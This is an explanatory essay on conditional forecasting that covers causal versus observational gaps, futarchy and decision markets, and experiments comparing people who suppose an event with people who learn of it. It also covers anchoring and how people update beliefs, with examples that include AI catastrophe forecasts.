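P(Y | do(X)) = 0.11 × 0.516 = 0.057

| | With a warning shot | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the danger is real | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Risk of catastrophe before any response | 0.155 | 0.08 |
| Risk of catastrophe, observational | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Risk of catastrophe, interventional | 0.057 | 0.11 |

If people responded to a deliberate warning shot as they would to any other, causing one would roughly halve the risk compared with preventing it, even though the observational gap is zero. Someone who concluded from the two equal forecasts that warning shots don't matter might suppress one, raising the risk from 0.08 to 0.11.

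In the warning-shot example, any response that multiplied the risk by between about 0.45 and 0.58 would keep the gap within one percentage point, and few forecasters could justify more precision than that. The example therefore doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.516. Weinberger discusses a precise version of the objection that such numbers are chosen to make the example work, which is that exact cancellation is infinitely rare among all the strengths two causal routes could have. But a small gap requires only approximate cancellation, which is much easier to get. Someone may also be trying to make the effects cancel, as with the city's police.

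*When Dependence Disappears* argues that a gap can nearly vanish without any such fine balance if the effect of X changes direction with circumstances. Suppose X raises the probability of Y from 0.30 to 0.50 in one kind of economy and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30 in another, and X is not evidence of which kind we are in. If the two kinds are equally likely, the probability of Y is 0.40 with or without X. Even if the first kind has a 60% chance, the probability is 0.42 with X and 0.38 without it, a gap one-fifth the size of the effect in either economy.

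Still, Weinberger recommends preferring explanations that don't depend on a coincidence, even though coincidences can't be shown to be improbable. When a forecast has a small gap, the better guess is therefore that the condition is irrelevant rather than that its effects happen to cancel, unless there is a specific reason to expect opposing effects, such as a hidden danger or an organisation whose job is to respond.

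### A large gap with no effect

As with the barometer and the rain, a common cause can also produce a gap where X has no effect at all. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a choice between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in the 2016 American presidential election, with North Korea threatening a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states of the world:

| Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Number of states | States with a nuclear attack |
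|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Loses power | Bush | 2 | 0 |

By stipulation, the choice of president does not affect whether there is an attack in any of the seven states. Two of them have an attack, so the interventional forecast is 2/7 whoever becomes president. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so the observational forecast is 1/3 if she wins. Bush wins in the other four, one of which has an attack, so the observational forecast is 1/4 if he wins. This gap of about eight percentage points arises because Kim is more likely to still be in power if Clinton wins.

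The gap disappears once we know whether Kim is in power, because under either president the risk is 1/2 if he is and zero if he is not. Anders_H points out that one could recover the causal answer by running a separate market for each possibility and weighting the results. But the number of markets would grow exponentially with the number of common causes, and people might not agree on what those causes are.

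### Can conditional markets reveal causes?

The example was part of an argument about "futarchy", Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by comparing conditional prediction markets. Dynomight makes the same objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation*: conditional markets give only observational forecasts, but a decision-maker needs interventional ones.

Letting the market make the decision does not automatically help. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. Only the coin with the higher price will be tossed, and bets on the other will be refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B if they may learn which side it lands on before the market closes, because if that side is tails, B's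 price will collapse and they will get their money back.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this analysis and quotes Dynomight's account of an actual trial, run by Bolton Bailey, in which people bid B far above A. But he thinks the problem is avoidable because it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends announcing clearly when the decision will happen and letting people with inside information trade beforehand, so that prices already reflect what the decision-maker knows.

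He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, so that the market gives good estimates of what happens without a change. One reader asked whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections, and it seems they would. If half of all proposals would otherwise pass, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, so the forecast for rejected proposals would mostly reflect those that failed for ordinary reasons.

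*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes randomising more thoroughly. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an action by what it is evidence for.) In 99.9% of cases, the organiser cancels all bets and may use the prices to decide. In the other 0.1%, the organiser chooses at random and the bets stand. Traders can therefore win or lose money only when the choice is random and reveals nothing about the world, so they should bet on its effects. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports a related academic result, that rules which always choose the best-looking option do not always reward honest forecasts, while rules with some randomness can.

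Readers objected that few traders would do careful research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a payoff. According to the post, the organiser could make up for this by offering a thousand times the subsidy at little extra expected cost, though other readers doubted that traders would tie up so much money. A more basic limit is that the scheme works only for decisions the organiser controls. For example, one reader wanted to know how likely Apple would be to win if it sued him, but he could not randomise Apple's decision to sue.

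Most conditional pairs have the same problem. Nobody can randomize whether a search engine gains market share or an AI system causes a disaster, and the causes of such events may also affect the outcome. Hanson's remedies can improve forecasts about a board's or a government's own decisions, but they don't justify treating gaps in general, large or small, as the size of an effect.

### What a claim of independence requires

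A forecaster who gives equal branches should say whether the claim is about news of X or about bringing X about. They should also be able to give a reason, and most of the reasons above imply that a slightly different question would produce a larger gap:

| Reason for the small gap | Question that should produce a larger one |
|---|---|
| Y has many other sufficient causes | The same question, assuming those causes are absent |
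| X is a weak proxy | The same question, with the event that matters as the condition |
| The horizon is too short | The same question with a later closing date |
| Others will offset X | The same question, assuming nobody responds |
| X has opposite effects in different circumstances | A separate question for each set of circumstances |
| The evidence from X cancels its effect | The same question, assuming that the hidden cause is present |

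In the warning-shot example, someone who had worked out the answer could say that, if the danger is definitely real, the risk is 0.20 without a warning shot and 0.10 with one. Someone who had just written down 0.08 twice would have no basis for those numbers. The same reasoning works for models, and a researcher can ask a model many such variants of the question.

If the forecaster claims that X is irrelevant to Y, there may be no variant with a large gap. The forecaster can still name the most plausible ways in which X might affect Y, or share a cause with it, and explain why each is too weak to matter. A long record would also help. Y should be about as common after X as after not-X across comparable questions on which the forecaster claimed independence. But an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would require roughly 350 resolved questions in each branch. Missed effects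 in opposite directions would also cancel out in the total, so the forecaster would need to say in advance whether X would make Y more or less likely if it did matter.

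## Do people respond less to a supposed event than to a known one?

Someone who understands how X bears on Y may still give nearly equal forecasts of Y with and without X, because they are only supposing that X happens. If so, they should respond more strongly when they learn that X has happened. Laboratory studies have found a difference of this kind, mostly in tasks with cards and coloured balls, where researchers can calculate the correct answer.

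### The Bayesian requirement

In Bayesian theory, supposing and learning lead to the same number. If someone learns X, and nothing else that bears on Y, their new probability of Y should be the one they previously gave on the supposition of X:

P(Y) after learning X = P(Y | X) before learning X

The forecaster in the running example puts Y at 0.24 unconditionally and at 0.60 if X happens, so they should move to 0.60 on learning X. But they might instead say 0.30 when supposing X and 0.60 on learning it. Before knowing whether X will happen, they would then think it fair to sell a bet for 30p that pays £1 if Y happens, with the 30p refunded if X does not happen. If X then happens, they would buy the same bet back for 60p. They lose 30p if X happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a bookmaker could add a small side bet on X that makes them lose either way.

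Outside the laboratory, people who learn that an event has happened often learn other relevant things at the same time. Someone who learns that the central bank has raised interest rates usually also learns by how much and what reasons it gave. They may then give a different forecast of a recession than they did when supposing a rise, without being inconsistent. A fair test has to give people who suppose the event and people who know of it the same information about everything except whether it has happened.

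### Two experiments with cards

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues ran three such tests with Princeton University students in *Updating* (2012). Two of the tests used decks of 20 cards, and each card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Each card test had 40 students, half as "learners" and half as "supposers". The students saw five decks, at about half a second per card so that they could not count. After seeing each deck, they shuffled it and put one card face down on the table.

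A learner then saw half of the card, for example its green square, and estimated the probability that the hidden half showed a dog. A supposer saw neither half and estimated the probability that the card showed a dog, supposing that its square was green. The researchers paired ("yoked") each supposer with the learner who had taken part just before and asked both the same five questions, so the choice of questions could not explain a difference in their answers.

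Learners were more accurate in both experiments. Their average error was 0.09 in the first and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for supposers. In each experiment, the learner did better in 16 of the 20 pairs.

If supposers had simply responded less to the condition, one might expect their answers to lie closer to 0.5. That happened in the second experiment, but in the first it was the supposers who gave the more extreme answers. The make-up of the decks helps to explain this. The table compares how far the answers were from 0.5, on average, with how far correct answers could be expected to be:

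| Average distance from 0.5 | First card experiment | Second card experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Learners | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Supposers | 0.19 | 0.18 |

In the first experiment, the colour of a card was only weakly related to the animal. The chance of a dog differed by at most 15 percentage points between green and yellow cards, compared with 51 to 71 points in the second experiment. Learners gave much more extreme answers when the decks justified them, while supposers were about equally extreme in both experiments. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that the reversal may simply reflect the learners' greater accuracy. The supposers' answers therefore followed the decks less closely, rather than being pulled towards 0.5 in general.

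Supposers did not ignore the condition altogether. In the second experiment, someone who ignored it would have answered about 0.5 every time, for an average error of about 0.30, but the supposers' error was only 0.21. Learners may also have done better simply because a green square on the table helped them remember the green cards, while supposers had only the word "green" as a reminder.

### The experiment on the 1992 election

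In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 60 other students about real events, the results of the 1992 American presidential election in 20 states where the outcome was hard to predict. Each of three groups had 20 students, who answered five questions each. For each question, a learner watched the experimenter look up on a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, with the results for other states hidden, and then estimated the probability that he had the same result in a second state. A supposer answered the same question while supposing that he had won or lost the first state. A control group estimated the probability for the second state alone.

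| | Learners | Supposers | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Average when the two states had the same result | 0.72 | 0.55 | not reported |
| Average when they had different results | 0.50 | 0.48 | not reported |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Learning the result in one state raised estimates for the other by 13 percentage points, while supposing it raised them by only two. The response of people who learned the result was about right on average, since 60% of the pairs had the same result. People who supposed it scored about as well as someone who answered 0.5 to every question, which guarantees a score of 0.25.

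Learners were also better at telling which pairs of states would have the same result. Their estimates were 22 points higher for those pairs than for the others, compared with seven points for supposers. Both groups came from the same student population and presumably knew about equally well which states tend to vote alike, so the supposers seem to have used that knowledge less. But some of the 22 points may reflect knowledge of the second state alone, and we cannot tell how much without the same breakdown for the control group.

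The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported test comparing learners with supposers implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16 points for the difference, which is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. For the difference between supposers and the control group, the interval is about −6 to +10 points. Supposing may therefore have had no effect, or it may have had most of the effect that learning had.

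The comparison is also flawed because learners saw a real result with every question, while supposers never learned any. By the fifth question, learners knew how Clinton had done in four other states, which could have improved their later estimates. The card experiments avoid this problem because a card from one deck provides no information about the next deck. They are therefore the cleaner test of the Bayesian requirement, although the election is much more like the questions forecasters answer.

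### Was it a failure of imagination?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that supposers may have had a "deficit of imagination" and been unable to simulate what it would be like to believe X. They give the example of lions roaming your neighbourhood. So much else about your view of the world would have to change that it would be hard to say in advance what probabilities you would then give to other events.

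Difficulty imagining the condition may matter with lions, but it explains the card experiments less convincingly, because anyone can imagine a green square. If supposers failed at something there, it was more likely at setting aside the yellow cards and judging how many of the green ones showed a dog. The experiments did not measure how vividly people imagined the condition, so we can't tell whether people failed to picture it or failed to work out what follows from it.

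Other experiments suggest that ease of imagination affects probability judgments. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Sanna and others on a war between the British and the Gurkhas. People considered a different outcome more likely after giving two thoughts about how it could have happened, but less likely if they had to give ten, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding so many as a sign that it was implausible. Telling forecasters to think harder about a condition might therefore backfire if they find it hard to think of anything.

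### One hypothetical or two

A forecaster answering a conditional pair has to both reason from an event that has not happened and consider its opposite. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, separated these two tasks in a preregistered online experiment with 450 people in Britain, 150 in each of three groups.

Everyone saw two bags of blue and orange balls and knew how many of each colour were in each bag. The computer picked a bag at random and drew one ball from it, and participants estimated the probability that it had picked bag A or bag B. They did this ten times, with different contents. The groups differed only in what they knew about the ball:

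- **Observed:** participants saw the ball's colour and then gave an estimate.
- **One hypothetical:** they gave an estimate for one colour, chosen at random, before seeing the ball.
- **Both hypotheticals:** they gave an estimate for blue and another for orange, on the same screen, before seeing the ball.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of reasoning about a hypothetical. The third group shows whether considering both possibilities helps.

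| | Observed | One hypothetical | Both hypotheticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 7.2 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Response to the evidence (1 is correct) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Both colours moved the estimate the same way | 6% | 14% | 8% |

One hypothetical increased the average error by more than half, and two hypotheticals increased it by a third. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not.

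The second row measures how strongly people responded to the colour of the ball. When the bags are equally likely, the correct odds for bag A are the ratio λ of the colour's share of bag A to its share of bag B. Aina and colleagues estimated the exponent α that best described the answers:

stated odds = λ^α

An exponent of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a smaller one means that people change their beliefs too little (underinference). Suppose that 85% of the balls in bag A and 15% of those in bag B are blue. The correct probability of bag A is 85% after a blue ball and 15% after an orange one, a gap of 70 points. Applying the exponents alone reduces the gap to about 58 points when people have seen the ball (0.76) and about 50 when they consider one hypothetical colour (0.63). The drop from 0.76 to 0.63 was statistically significant, but the drop to 0.70 was not. On this measure, most of the shortfall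 was already there when people had seen the ball, and considering a hypothetical one added to it.

The last row shows how often people made a more basic mistake. If a blue ball makes bag A more likely, an orange one must make it less likely, but some people gave estimates above 50% for both colours, or below 50% for both. People made this mistake more than twice as often with one hypothetical ball as with an observed one. People who gave one hypothetical answer at a time were also less consistent when the same problem came up again in a slightly different form.

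The payments may have contributed to these errors. In the one-hypothetical group, an answer counted only if the ball turned out to be the colour in question. Otherwise the participant received a fixed £1, so participants had less reason to be careful. But they spent about as long on each answer (31 seconds) as those who had seen the ball (27 seconds), and they rated the task as more difficult. Practice did not help them either, as their error grew by 0.4 points per round. Having to suppose the ball's colour also reduced accuracy about as much for people who scored well on a short test of reflective thinking as for those who scored badly.

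Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists whether estimates for both hypothetical colours would be more or less accurate than estimates for an observed ball. Of these, 61% expected no significant difference and 37% expected the hypothetical estimates to be more accurate. Only one economist predicted the actual result, that they would be less accurate.

### When comparing the branches helps

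The economists who predicted no difference were right about some of the bags. In four of the ten rounds, the bags were symmetric, meaning blue was as common in one as orange was in the other, as in the 85% and 15% example. In these rounds, one hypothetical raised the error by 4.5 points, but two raised it by only one point, which was not significant. In the six asymmetric rounds, one hypothetical raised the error by 3.6 points and two raised it by 3.3, so seeing both possibilities rather than one made no detectable difference. The overall increase of a third therefore depends partly on how many asymmetric rounds the researchers included.

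Symmetric bags are easier to compare because the answers for a blue ball and an orange ball mirror each other. If a blue ball implies an 85% chance of bag A, an orange ball implies an 85% chance of bag B, so people can check one answer against the other. But if blue balls make up 95% of bag A and 30% of bag B, a blue ball implies a 76% chance of bag A (95/125), while an orange ball implies a 93% chance of bag B (70/75). Someone who expects these answers to mirror each other will get at least one wrong. People gave mirrored answers in 14% of asymmetric cases, and the error grew as the bags became more asymmetric only in those cases.

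This matters for conditional pairs because a rare condition is asymmetric in the same sense. Aina and colleagues measured asymmetry by comparing how strongly each colour favoured one of the bags:

asymmetry = (stronger ratio − weaker ratio) / (stronger ratio + weaker ratio)

When bag A has 95% blue balls and bag B has 30%, orange is 14 times as common in B as in A, and blue is 3.2 times as common in A as in B, so the asymmetry is 0.63. In the running example, where X has a probability of 0.10, X is 4.75 times as likely when Y happens as when it doesn't, while not-X is only 1.26 times as likely when Y doesn't happen as when it does. This gives an asymmetry of 0.58, nearly as high as for the bags. If X had a probability of 0.5 and the probability of Y stayed at 0.60 with X and 0.20 without it, the asymmetry would be only 0.08.

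If the urn results carry over, asking for both branches together should help most when X is about as likely as not, and may do little when X is rare. In asymmetric rounds, people also underinferred more from the rarer, more informative colour, whether or not they had seen the ball. When X is rare, a forecaster with the same habit would respond too little in the X branch, where most of the penalty for ignoring X arises.

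The format of a survey may therefore affect the gaps it records. McCaslin and colleagues' respondents considered one hypothetical at a time, whereas Metaculus shows its users both branches. This difference could explain some of the small gaps in McCaslin and colleagues' data, but nobody seems to have asked human forecasters the same questions in both formats.

### Replications and later work

There seems to be no direct replication of the card or election experiments, but the urn experiment closely resembles the card tasks and had far larger groups. It confirms that people make larger errors when they suppose, though the increase was four points, compared with seven or eight for the cards. It also makes memory less likely to explain the whole effect, because participants knew the contents of the bags and did not have to remember cards.

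Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) used a different task. As Munnich and colleagues describe it, participants read about the design of a scientific experiment, then some were told its result while others considered the same result as a hypothetical. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought a repetition was more likely to turn out the same way. Chen, Kwan and colleagues replicated the finding in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they tested 608 people and found a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

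Munnich and colleagues found little sign of the effect in two experiments, with 112 and 166 people. But they had changed the design by asking everyone, just before the ratings, to explain how the study could have come out differently. This may have removed the bias, since Slovic and Fischhoff had found that a similar instruction reduced it.

These studies have no correct answer, so it is unclear which group was mistaken. Supposers may have given the result too little weight, or learners may have given it too much because a known result soon seems inevitable. The second reading has some support, since explaining the opposite result reduces the effect. The card, election and urn studies did have an outcome or a calculation to compare the answers with, and learners were closer to it.

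People can also be slow to revise their probabilities when an event is known rather than supposed. In *Category-based updating*, Zhao and Osherson (2014) studied how people revise a set of probabilities after ruling out one outcome, and found that people tended to leave the probabilities of salient events unchanged.

### From urns to geopolitical questions

An urn task gives participants all the information they need, so they only have to do the arithmetic. Someone asked how a trade embargo would affect a government's survival also has to decide what the embargo would lead to and how strongly. Aina and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract task may have made the hypotheticals unusually hard to imagine, so more concrete and familiar events might produce smaller errors. But a concrete question also requires more steps of reasoning, and supposing an event rather than knowing it happened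 could add error at each step.

In *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) give a mathematical account of how people might respond less to a supposed event than to a known one. They represent a situation as a network of causes and effects, and a person's reasoning as a series of steps along it. In their model, people can take fewer steps from something hypothetical than from something they have observed.

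Suppose that an embargo is as likely as not. It would raise the probability of a fuel shortage from 0.2 to 0.8, and a shortage would raise the probability that the government falls from 0.2 to 0.6. If the embargo matters only through fuel, the correct forecasts are:

P(falls | embargo) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(falls | no embargo) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

Now suppose a person can reason from the embargo to the shortage but draws no further conclusion from a shortage that is itself only hypothetical. They would correctly say that an embargo makes a shortage much more likely, but would leave their forecast of the government's fall at the unconditional 0.40 in both branches. If they read in the news that there was a shortage, they would say 0.60. A modest handicap at each step can therefore eliminate the gap between the two branches by the end of a chain.

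The model is theoretical and draws its support from earlier experiments, including some on auctions. In a sealed-bid auction for something of uncertain value, winning suggests that the other bidders had less favourable information. People tend to overlook this when they bid, because winning is still hypothetical, and they do badly as a result. In an open auction, they can watch their rivals drop out, and in the experiments that Ellis and Spiegler cite, their behaviour was closer to the rational benchmark. This is some evidence that the problem extends beyond cards and urns, although open and sealed auctions also differ in other ways. The model also implies that being able to take more steps does not always make beliefs more accurate, so longer reasoning may not fix the problem.

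How much of forecasters' insensitivity supposing can explain depends on which experiment better represents forecasting. In the urn task, supposing reduced the response to evidence by about a sixth compared with learning. An effect of that size would shrink a 12-point gap to about ten points, so it could not explain why some forecasters do not change their estimate at all. In the election experiment, supposing removed nearly the whole response, and people had to work out for themselves how the events were connected, as forecasters do. But that experiment had small groups and a flawed comparison, so it cannot establish that supposing has such a large effect on real questions.

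A better test would use real events that most participants have not heard about, such as the result of a minor foreign election last month. Researchers would tell one group only that X had happened, ask a second group to suppose that it had, and give a third group no condition. All three groups would then forecast Y. Each participant would answer one question per topic, so that those told about X could not accumulate extra information. Researchers could run the same comparison on language models. For people, the most informative version would include experienced forecasters, since the participants in the cards, election and urn experiments were students and members of the public.

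## Does the unconditional estimate act as an anchor?

In the urn experiment, people changed their estimates too little even after seeing the ball, so having to suppose the condition can't fully explain small gaps. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which forecasters stay too close to their unconditional estimate of Y.

### The hypothesis as a formula

Write L(p) for the log-odds of a probability p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the evidence supports a certain forecast for one branch, and the forecaster gives it a weight w between 0 and 1. Anchoring then implies:

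L(stated forecast) = w × L(forecast the evidence supports) + (1 − w) × L(unconditional estimate)

A forecaster with a weight of 1 is not anchored at all, and one with a weight of 0 repeats the unconditional estimate in both branches. In the running example, the evidence supports 0.60 if X happens and 0.20 if it doesn't, and the unconditional estimate is 0.24. With a weight of 0.3 on the evidence, the two branches become:

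Given X: 0.3 × 0.405 + 0.7 × (−1.153) = −0.69, a probability of 0.335

Given not-X: 0.3 × (−1.386) + 0.7 × (−1.153) = −1.22, a probability of 0.227

The gap is now 0.11 instead of 0.40. But the two branches still average out to almost the same unconditional estimate:

0.10 × 0.335 + 0.90 × 0.227 = 0.238

This differs from 0.24 by only 0.002, so checking the forecasts against the law of total probability would not reveal the anchoring. If the forecaster averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, the branches would be 0.348 and 0.228, and there would be no discrepancy. This is true for any weight on the unconditional estimate, because both branches move towards the number they have to average out to.

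We can't infer the weight from the stated pair either, because someone whose evidence supported 0.335 and 0.227 would give the same answers without anchoring. To tell an anchored forecaster from an unanchored one, we need either an independent estimate of what the evidence supports or a way to change the anchor and see whether the answers change with it.

Rearranging the formula shows how anchoring relates to underinference:

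L(stated forecast) = L(unconditional estimate) + w × [L(forecast the evidence supports) − L(unconditional estimate)]

The term in square brackets is how far the forecaster should move under Bayes' rule, and w is the fraction of that distance they actually move. So w plays the same role as the urn experiment's exponent α, which was 0.76 for people who had seen the ball. But the two bags in that experiment were equally likely, so the starting point was 50%. People who stayed too close to their starting point would have given the same answers as people who were drawn to 50%.

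### Three pulls that look alike

A forecaster might be drawn towards their own unconditional estimate, towards 50%, or towards a number shown in the question, such as a community forecast. The table compares these pulls for two outcomes, with unconditional estimates of 5% and 95%. In both cases, X has a probability of 0.10, the weight on the evidence is 0.3, and the number shown is 30%. Each cell gives the forecast if X happens, the forecast if it doesn't, and their weighted average.

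| | Unconditional estimate of 5% | Unconditional estimate of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 20%, 3%, average 5% | 80%, 97%, average 95% |
| Pull towards own estimate | 8%, 4%, average 5% | 92%, 96%, average 95% |
| Pull towards 50% | 40%, 27%, average 28% | 60%, 73%, average 72% |
| Pull towards a shown 30% | 27%, 17%, average 18% | 46%, 60%, average 59% |

All three pulls reduce the log-odds difference between the branches by the same proportion, from 1.98 to 0.59, because the anchor is the same in both branches and cancels out. The pulls differ in the level of the forecasts they produce. A pull towards the forecaster's own estimate raises the lower forecast and lowers the higher one, while a pull towards 50% raises both when the outcome is unlikely and lowers both when it is likely.

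A pull towards 50% can look like an overreaction. In the first column, a forecaster who starts at 5% and says 40% if X happens seems to have responded far too strongly, since the evidence supports only 20%. The insensitivity shows only when we also see that the forecaster says 27% if X doesn't happen. A survey that asks for P(Y) and P(Y | X) but not P(Y | not-X) would miss it.

The averages in the table make a pull towards 50% easy to detect only if the unconditional estimate is not pulled too. If it is, it rises from 5% to 29%, and the pair's average of 28% again looks consistent with that estimate.

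A community forecast is different because it may contain real information. Someone who treats it purely as evidence about Y should multiply the odds in both branches by the same factor, which would leave the log-odds difference at 1.98. Moving towards the community's number can therefore be reasonable, but the sign of anchoring is that this difference also shrinks.

### How people respond to evidence of different strengths

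The classic experiments on anchoring use numbers that people are shown. In the best-known one, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This shows that an irrelevant number can influence an estimate. It doesn't show that people stay too close to a relevant number of their own, such as an unconditional estimate, which is often a sensible place to start.

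Experiments on belief updating, which usually use urns or decks of cards as in the previous section, come closer to this question. Benjamin's 2019 review concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler say in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that the experiments Benjamin reviewed almost always used strong evidence.

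Augenblick and colleagues therefore tested weak evidence too. A computer picked one of two decks at random, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Each of 500 online participants saw a single card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to calculate.

On average, people updated too much when the more common suit made up less than about 64% of a deck, and too little when it made up more. They treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. When the two decks were identical, so the card was uninformative, 96% of answers were exactly 50%.

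If S is the correct change in log-odds, this curve describes the average change people made:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

In the running example, news of X should move the log-odds of Y by 1.56, but the curve would reduce this to 1.23. News of not-X should move them by only 0.23, and the curve would increase this to 0.29. The forecasts would become 0.52 and 0.19, shrinking the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.33. A weight of 0.3 would therefore be a much larger distortion than people showed in response to a single card. The curve comes from a task with equal starting probabilities, but Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in a follow-up with unequal ones.

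In another experiment, closer to an ordinary forecast, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning a hypothetical game, and then asked again after a new event in that game, such as a basket. The fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted late in the game. A general tendency to stick to their first estimate should have made them underreact throughout. Prices in sports betting and stock options similarly moved too much long before the result and too little shortly before it.

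Augenblick and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because people know which way to update but are unsure how far. They therefore make a close to typical update, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* makes a related assumption, that people start with a sense from experience of how strong a signal is and adjust it only partially. In both accounts, people anchor on a usual amount of change rather than on the unconditional estimate.

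This explanation applies only when people know whether the evidence makes Y more or less likely. When they don't, Augenblick and colleagues predict that they will stay close to their starting estimate. A basketball fan knows that scoring makes a team more likely to win, but someone forecasting extinction on the assumption that an AI warning shot happens may not know whether to raise or lower their estimate. They would then look anchored even if their real difficulty was not knowing which way to adjust.

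Bastianello and Imas (2025) note in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that people mostly underreact in experiments like the one with cards but mostly overreact in surveys of economic and financial forecasts. In those surveys, underreaction is more common at short horizons and for quantities that change slowly.

### Uncertainty and the pull towards 50%

People may also give moderate answers because they are unsure how to work out the right one. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people for a probability and how sure they were that it was within one percentage point of the best possible answer. They call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. In their model, people reach a noisy answer by thinking about the problem, then average it with the default they would have given without thinking. This has the same form as the anchoring formula,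 except that it averages probabilities and the default is an intermediate value such as 50%.

One of their experiments, with 500 people, used bags of red and blue balls. Unlike the experiments with equally likely bags, it varied the starting probability of a bag (the base rate) from 1% to 99%, so it can help to separate a pull towards the base rate from a pull towards 50%. Participants saw one, three or five balls. Enke and Graeber estimated how strongly the answers responded to the base rate and to the evidence from the balls:

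L(stated probability) = a × L(base rate) + b × log likelihood ratio + constant

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely one bag was to produce the balls than the other. The table compares the estimates with those each kind of pull would produce on its own.

| | Response to base rate (a) | Response to evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 |
| Pull towards the base rate only | 1 | below 1 |
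| Pull towards 50% only | below 1 | the same as a |
| Participants with no cognitive uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Participants with cognitive uncertainty of 50% | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Participants gave the base rate too little weight, which a pull towards the base rate cannot explain. They gave the evidence even less weight, so a pull towards 50% cannot be the whole explanation. Both pulls may have affected their estimates, but people also tend to respond too little to larger sample sizes, which could account for some of the weak response to the evidence. Greater uncertainty went with a weaker response to both the base rate and the evidence, so uncertain people were not simply staying close to the base rate.

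Enke and Graeber found similar compression when 1,000 people forecast the American stock market. Less certain people gave answers closer to 50%, overestimating the chance of unlikely returns and underestimating the chance of likely ones. Making the laboratory tasks more complex increased both uncertainty and compression.

A pull towards 50% is a poor explanation for the small gaps in the AI extinction forecasts. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave an average unconditional estimate of 0.25%. If they had given a default of 50% a tenth of the weight, averaging in log odds, even an irrelevant condition would have raised that estimate to about 0.45%, or 1.8 times as high. The middle half of their relative risks ranged only from 1.0 to 1.5.

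Anchoring on forecasters' own unconditional estimates fits these small changes better, but it does not fit the whole distribution. If everyone adjusted by the same fraction, most people who thought a condition relevant would change their estimates a little. On the AI lock-out question, three of the eight superforecasters did not change their estimates, and one raised theirs a hundredfold. Either the weights differ greatly between people or forecasters disagree about whether the condition matters, and we can't tell which from the anchoring formula.

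### How people arrive at a conditional probability

If the unconditional estimate acts as an anchor, people reach a conditional forecast by adjusting that estimate. Textbooks define the conditional probability of Y given X as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of X. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, tested whether people do anything like this division.

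In two experiments, each with 45 Princeton students, the students briefly saw coloured shapes on a screen and estimated probabilities, such as that a random shape was red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square assuming that it was red. They answered these questions in separate trials and did not seem to notice that the same set of shapes reappeared. In a third experiment, 557 members of the public answered questions about 12 pairs of future events, such as how likely a crewed Mars landing is by 2050 if NASA and the European Space Agency merge by 2030. Each person answered only one question about any pair.

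The table gives average results from the second and third experiments. The first ratio is the textbook definition of conditional probability. The second replaces P(X) with the sum of P(X and Y) and P(X and not-Y), which should equal P(X).

| | Correct answer | Direct estimate | First ratio | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, low probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Shapes, medium probability | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
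| Shapes, high probability | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Future events | unknown | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

People's direct estimates were quite accurate for the shapes, but the first ratio was far too high and sometimes impossible, so they evidently did not make their estimates by dividing the probabilities they gave separately. The second ratio came much closer, because people's probabilities for "X and Y" and "X and not-Y" added up to more than their probability for X. For the future events, the two parts averaged 0.43 and 0.42, but X averaged only 0.46.

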